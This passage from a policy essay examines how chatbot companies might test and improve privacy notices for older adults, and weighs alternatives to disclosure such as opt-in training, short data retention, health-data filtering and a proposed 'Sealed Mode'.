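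The formula assumes a random sample of older users, which a company is unlikely to get. Volunteers from a senior centre may be more sociable or healthier than people who rarely leave home, and a larger sample would not correct this bias.

Comparisons need more people. With 96 in each group, the test would probably detect a gap between 80% success among older adults and 94% among younger ones, but it could easily miss a gap of 5 points. A company would need about 290 people for each version to show that a new page had raised success from 70% to 80%.

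Before paying for the full test, the company should try early drafts on about ten older people at a time and fix the worst faults. A problem that affects one person in four has a 94% chance of showing up at least once in a group of ten (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

### Pass marks

Medicine regulators again offer a precedent. Under *Decision no 6* (2010) from Romania's medicines agency (ANM), a leaflet test is satisfactory if 90% of participants can find the required information and 90% of those can show that they understand it, which means 81% of all participants do both.

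| Measure | Proposed pass mark for older adults | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find and explain each of the six answers within the time limit | 80% | Close to the standard for medicine leaflets |
| Turn off training without help | 80% | An explanation is of little use to someone who can't act on it |
| Believe that a deleted chat is always gone | No more than 5% | This mistake could lead people to share more |
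| Find and explain each answer, in every age band | 70% | Good results at 65 should not hide failure at 85 |

These pass marks are a judgement, and no calculation can show that the mark should be 80% rather than 75%. A disclosure can meet the 80% mark even if one older person in five fails, which is another reason to have a telephone line. Under the 5% limit, up to four people out of 96 can hold the false belief, but the true share could still be as high as 10%.

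The company should apply the pass marks to each question separately. Otherwise, high scores on easy questions about what data it keeps could offset low scores on a hard one about who reads the chats. It should also publish the results for younger adults. If younger adults fail too, the company needs to rewrite the page. A large gap between the groups would suggest barriers that affect older people more.

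Passing a test would not prove that people can understand the page at home. RAPS's *European Commission Recommends Changes to SmPC* reports that, despite the testing rules for medicine leaflets, the Commission found their language often too complex and elderly people among those particularly disadvantaged. ISO recommends that organisations keep evaluating how people use a document after publishing it. A chatbot company could repeat a small test each year and record the questions people ask its telephone staff.

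### Cost, product changes, regional law and liability

Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. One interviewer holding six one-hour sessions a day could interview 96 people in 16 working days. The telephone line would cost far more because it would have to stay open. A small maker of companion devices might not be able to afford either, but it could start from a page that a trade association or regulator had already tested, then check its own version with ten people at a time.

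Frequent changes are a more serious problem. Anthropic lists seven updates to its privacy policy between December 2024 and July 2026, about one every three months. But several were minor, such as a new link, and would not have altered any of the six answers. A company could limit retesting to questions whose answer or control had changed. It would also need to check before each release that the app's labels still match those on the page, which software can do.

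People's legal rights differ by region, so parts of the page must differ too. OpenAI's practices vary less. Its April policy for Korea explains training in the same words as the American version (OpenAI, 2026). The company could describe its practices on a common page, add the local rights, and use the user's account to choose which version to show. Each translation would need its own test, because a term that is clear in English may not be clear in Korean.

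Lawyers will worry most about a short page that conflicts with the full policy. Trying to protect the company with a line stating that the full policy prevails would defeat the purpose of the page, because the company could then disown an answer that the woman with the tablets had relied on. The line might not even protect the company from a charge of deception.

A fairer rule would require the company to follow whichever version protects the user more. That would give it a strong reason to keep the two consistent. It could do so by writing both from a single list of practices and conditions, and having a lawyer check each line whenever the list changes.

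This rule could also tempt a company to make the short page vague, but the test provides some protection against that. If the company wrote only that it "may" keep "some" chats "as needed", participants could not explain how long it keeps them, and the page would fail.

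## Would better disclosure be enough?

Better disclosure would probably not be enough. A clear notice could help the woman with the new blood pressure tablets decide what to leave out of her message and lead her to the setting for model training. It would not get her better terms or reduce what hackers could steal from the company, and it would not protect her husband, who never sees it. Those problems call for different defaults or for limits on what the company may do with her words.

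### The case against relying on notices

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that laws requiring companies to inform people usually fail. They found several hundred such laws in just three US states. Such a law works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies explain them well, and people notice, understand, remember and use them, and these conditions are rarely all met.

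Even a good privacy notice is only one of many notices people are expected to read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider imagine Chris Consumer, who reads everything companies are required to tell him. He starts the day with the warnings on his medicines and falls asleep that evening over the papers for refinancing his house. The woman with the tablets also has a medicine leaflet to read, and it may be more useful for her dizziness than anything OpenAI publishes.

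Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024) cites a well-known 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that an American would spend about 201 hours a year reading the privacy policy of every website they visited. That figure lies between 244 hours for reading every word (about 1,462 policies at ten minutes each) and 154 hours for skimming.

The estimate is a weaker objection to chatbot notices than it looks, because few people use more than a handful of chatbots. Someone who read one average chatbot policy four times a year would need less than an hour. Lack of time is a good reason not to expect people to read every policy, but a weaker reason not to ask them to read the policy of the service they ask about their health.

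Solove's argument about judgement is harder to answer. After more than 25 years of studying privacy, he still doesn't know enough to decide confidently whether to use a home assistant. To do so, he would have to question the company's engineers, read its contracts with other firms and check its security. The benefit is immediate, while any harm is uncertain and may be years away. Even a clear notice telling the woman that contractors read some chats wouldn't let her work out how likely they are to read hers, or what might follow.

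Even with better disclosure, an older adult can't negotiate the terms of a privacy policy. *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (Susser, 2019) gives the example of grandparents who must accept a social network's terms or miss pictures of their grandchildren. Many would accept the terms no matter how well they understood them.

Asking for consent more often can make this worse, since people start clicking just to get rid of the requests. Corren, another legal scholar, wants regulators to weigh the burden that consent requests place on people, as they already weigh the burden that regulation places on firms.

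A clear notice can even weaken a person's legal position. US courts can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract term, often partly because the company hid it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that a company can defeat a claim of unfairness by showing that it disclosed the term properly.

In some trials, redesigned consent forms and shopping terms improved understanding. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) is therefore too sweeping when it concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". But there is much less evidence that better understanding changes what people agree to.

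### What a notice can do without consent

Susser accepts that individual consent is a poor way to protect privacy, but argues that notices are useful even if nobody treats clicking "agree" as consent. Someone who knows that staff read chats can leave out names. An adviser at a senior centre could read a policy once and explain it to fifty people, and a daughter could explain it to her mother.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that consumer watchdogs need mandatory disclosures, because watchdogs can get information in other ways and often rely on product tests. This argument is convincing for products such as toasters, but less so for chatbots. Outsiders can detect some of the data that a chatbot app sends to other companies, but they can't see how long its maker keeps a conversation or who reads it. To study these practices, King and colleagues, like Christakis, had to rely largely on what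 the companies published.

Published promises also give regulators something to enforce. In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, the legal scholar Eric Orts argues that mandatory financial reports probably reduce fraud, since investors and governments can go to court over lies and hidden facts. The US government's case about deleted Alexa recordings likewise rested on the difference between what Amazon promised and what it allegedly did. Some of Orts's other examples, such as passports and tax returns, are less relevant because they involve people giving information to the state.

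Writing a notice can also change a company's behaviour. Susser describes research by Peter Swire on a 1999 US law that made financial companies send customers privacy notices. Many companies had to investigate how they shared data, often for the first time, and decided to change some of their practices. Customers may have benefited from these changes even if they threw the notices away.

People 65 and older have the same right as younger people to decide how their data is used. Solove opposes leaving every choice to the government, because some people want to exchange their data for discounts or free services. A woman of 74 may be glad for her chats to improve the answers that other patients get, and a ban that applied only to older users would deny her that choice because of her age.

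This is a good argument for clear notices and real options, but it doesn't justify training on chats by default, because people who have never heard of the setting haven't decided whether to allow it.

### Training only with prior agreement

King and colleagues recommend that policymakers require developers to ask users before training on their chats. They also call for a federal privacy law, standardised, user-friendly explanations of AI training, automatic filtering of personal information, and more investment in AI that needs less personal data.

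Developers say they use chats to improve their products. OpenAI tells users that training on their content makes ChatGPT "better for you and everyone who uses it". Microsoft argues that more varied conversations help its Copilot assistant understand regional languages and cultural references. This reasoning could also apply to age, since a model that learned mainly from younger people might misunderstand how an 80-year-old describes a symptom. But King and colleagues note that the companies leave the risks out of these appeals. Developers also typically exclude business customers' data from training by default, so they can run a chatbot without training on every conversation.

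King and colleagues expect most users to keep whatever default they are given for the use of their data in training, but they base this on general research about defaults and don't measure how many chatbot users do so. The closest evidence is the UK survey by Malki and colleagues, in which most chatbot users didn't know that they could opt out. If companies had to ask first, those people's data would be left out of training unless they agreed.

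Nobody knows how many would then agree. Most people in that survey were not very worried about training, so many might say yes to a fair question. Others might say yes without thinking. Nearly all the parents who failed the quiz about the children's learning app consented anyway. The number would also depend on the design, since two companies could both describe their systems as opt-in and collect very different numbers of chats. One that put a large "Agree" button on its set-up screen might get nearly as many as it has now, while one that left the switch off in a settings menu would probably get far fewer.

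Anthropic has used both systems, so it could provide better evidence by publishing the share of Claude users whose chats were available for training before and after its 2025 change, ideally by age group.

An opt-in system would still need a notice. Before agreeing, people need to know what training means, whether it covers old chats, and that changing their minds later won't undo training already done.

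### Keeping less, and filtering the rest

OpenAI and Google already keep temporary chats only for short periods. If a company made a short period the default for all chats, hackers or a court could obtain less, and users would not have to do anything. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, 45% of whom thought chatbot companies should never store health information.

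Automatic deletion is a problem for people who return to old chats to check what they were told about their tablets. The app could ask before deleting a chat, or let users save individual conversations. Christakis also recommends that people be able to keep their full history without having to allow training on it or accept longer storage. The company would have to disclose any exceptions to the deletion period, whatever its length. A three-day default would badly mislead users if chats that reviewers had seen were kept for three years.

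Filtering reduces what a company learns from the chats it keeps. Microsoft says it removes details such as names, phone numbers and addresses before training. A filter that removed only these would leave in the woman's medicines, her money problem and her husband's dementia. King and colleagues want filters to remove health data too. That would remove most of her message, if the software recognised "dizzy in the mornings" as health data.

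### Limits that apply whatever the user clicks

Solove proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", a weak permission that allows only restricted uses and can be declared invalid by regulators. Companies would have to obtain consent appropriately and, even after people clicked "agree", respect their reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risks.

The duty to respect expectations could solve the problem with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. Most people who press it probably expect to send only a rating. A regulator could decide that OpenAI may not treat the rating as permission to train on the whole conversation, even though a help page discloses this practice.

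Broad duties have the same weakness as "clear and plain language", because a company can't be sure in advance what counts as unreasonable. A specific ban is easier to enforce but may block something useful. If a law stopped staff from ever reading health chats, for example, they might not discover that the chatbot was giving dangerous advice about blood thinners. The Senate's proposed Senior Chatbot Protection Act would allow necessary uses for this reason, though people will disagree about which uses are necessary.

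Limits can also make notices simpler. Susser argues that companies could write shorter notices if they no longer had to describe everything that might happen to a person's data. If the law required companies to erase every deleted chat promptly, the sentence "You can delete your chats at any time" would leave out much less.

### Sealed Mode

Christakis's main proposal is Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled part of a chatbot for sensitive topics such as health. By default, the company would not use these conversations for advertising, or for training except in narrow safety cases set out in advance. It would delete the conversations quickly and keep any memory of the user's health separate from the ordinary chatbot. The user could view or erase that memory. Staff could open a conversation only in exceptional cases that met set criteria, and the company would log their access for independent review.

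Staff may still be able to read a temporary chat. Sealed Mode would restrict what the company can do, but the chatbot could still remember that the woman takes a blood thinner.

Christakis wants technical barriers to support these promises. OpenAI narrowed its promise about health conversations within months of making it. A company would find it harder to reverse a restriction built into its servers, especially if outsiders checked the servers. Christakis leaves open whether that check should come from a voluntary standard, a certificate or a regulator.

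As evidence that this is possible, Christakis points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests on servers designed to retain nothing and to keep the data inaccessible to Apple. Meta has described a similar system for WhatsApp. These examples support only part of the proposal, because both systems are designed not to keep requests. Sealed Mode would keep information about a person's health and let staff see it in an emergency, which is a harder combination to secure.

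Users would also have to find Sealed Mode. The woman would probably type her question into the ordinary box, as she always does. The chatbot could offer to move a health question to the sealed area, but this would work only if its software recognised the topic and the company erased the original copy. A request for low-sugar recipes might never trigger the offer. Applying the same protections to every chat would avoid this problem, but it would cost developers more.

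The name "Sealed" could also encourage too much trust. Solove cites a 2014 Pew survey in which 52% of people wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy kept all their information confidential, and "sealed" suggests even more secrecy than "privacy policy" does. The company would need to explain on the screen when staff can look, and that a court might still demand whatever it has kept.

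### Back to the medicine question

The table applies these options to the woman's message about her tablets, her dizziness and her husband.

| Possible harm | What a clear notice could do | What a default or limit could do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read about her husband's dementia | Prompt her to leave it out, if she sees the notice in time | Sealed Mode would make this rare |
| The company trains on her chat because she never found the setting | Help only if she reads it and acts | Opt-in training would prevent it, unless she agrees out of habit |
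| A thumbs-up overrides her choice | Warn her beside the button | A ban on the override would prevent it |
| She sees advertisements based on her illness | Lead her to the advertising settings | A ban on using health chats for advertising would prevent it |
| Hackers steal the chat two years later | Persuade her to share less | Short retention would leave less to steal |
| The company loosens its terms after she has written | Give her a chance to delete the chat | A rule that old chats keep their old terms would prevent it |
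| She is too worried to ask about her dizziness | Make this more likely | Sealed Mode might reassure her enough to ask |

The notice would be most useful for the detail about her husband. She could write "nobody at home could call for help if I fell", which gives the chatbot the relevant fact without revealing his diagnosis. She can't leave out the two medicines, because her question is about taking them together. Once she decides to ask, her privacy depends on what the company does with the information she had to give.

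A warning could also do harm. Christakis notes that people who are unsure about confidentiality may avoid the most valuable uses of a chatbot. If her dizziness is a sign that something is wrong, staying silent could hurt her more than having a stranger read her message. A good notice might therefore suggest that she ask her pharmacist, who is bound by HIPAA.

Her husband can't protect himself by reading anything, because he doesn't know about the message and his dementia may prevent him from understanding a notice or agreeing to its terms. If his wife includes his diagnosis in the message, only a limit on what the company does with information about people other than the user can protect him.
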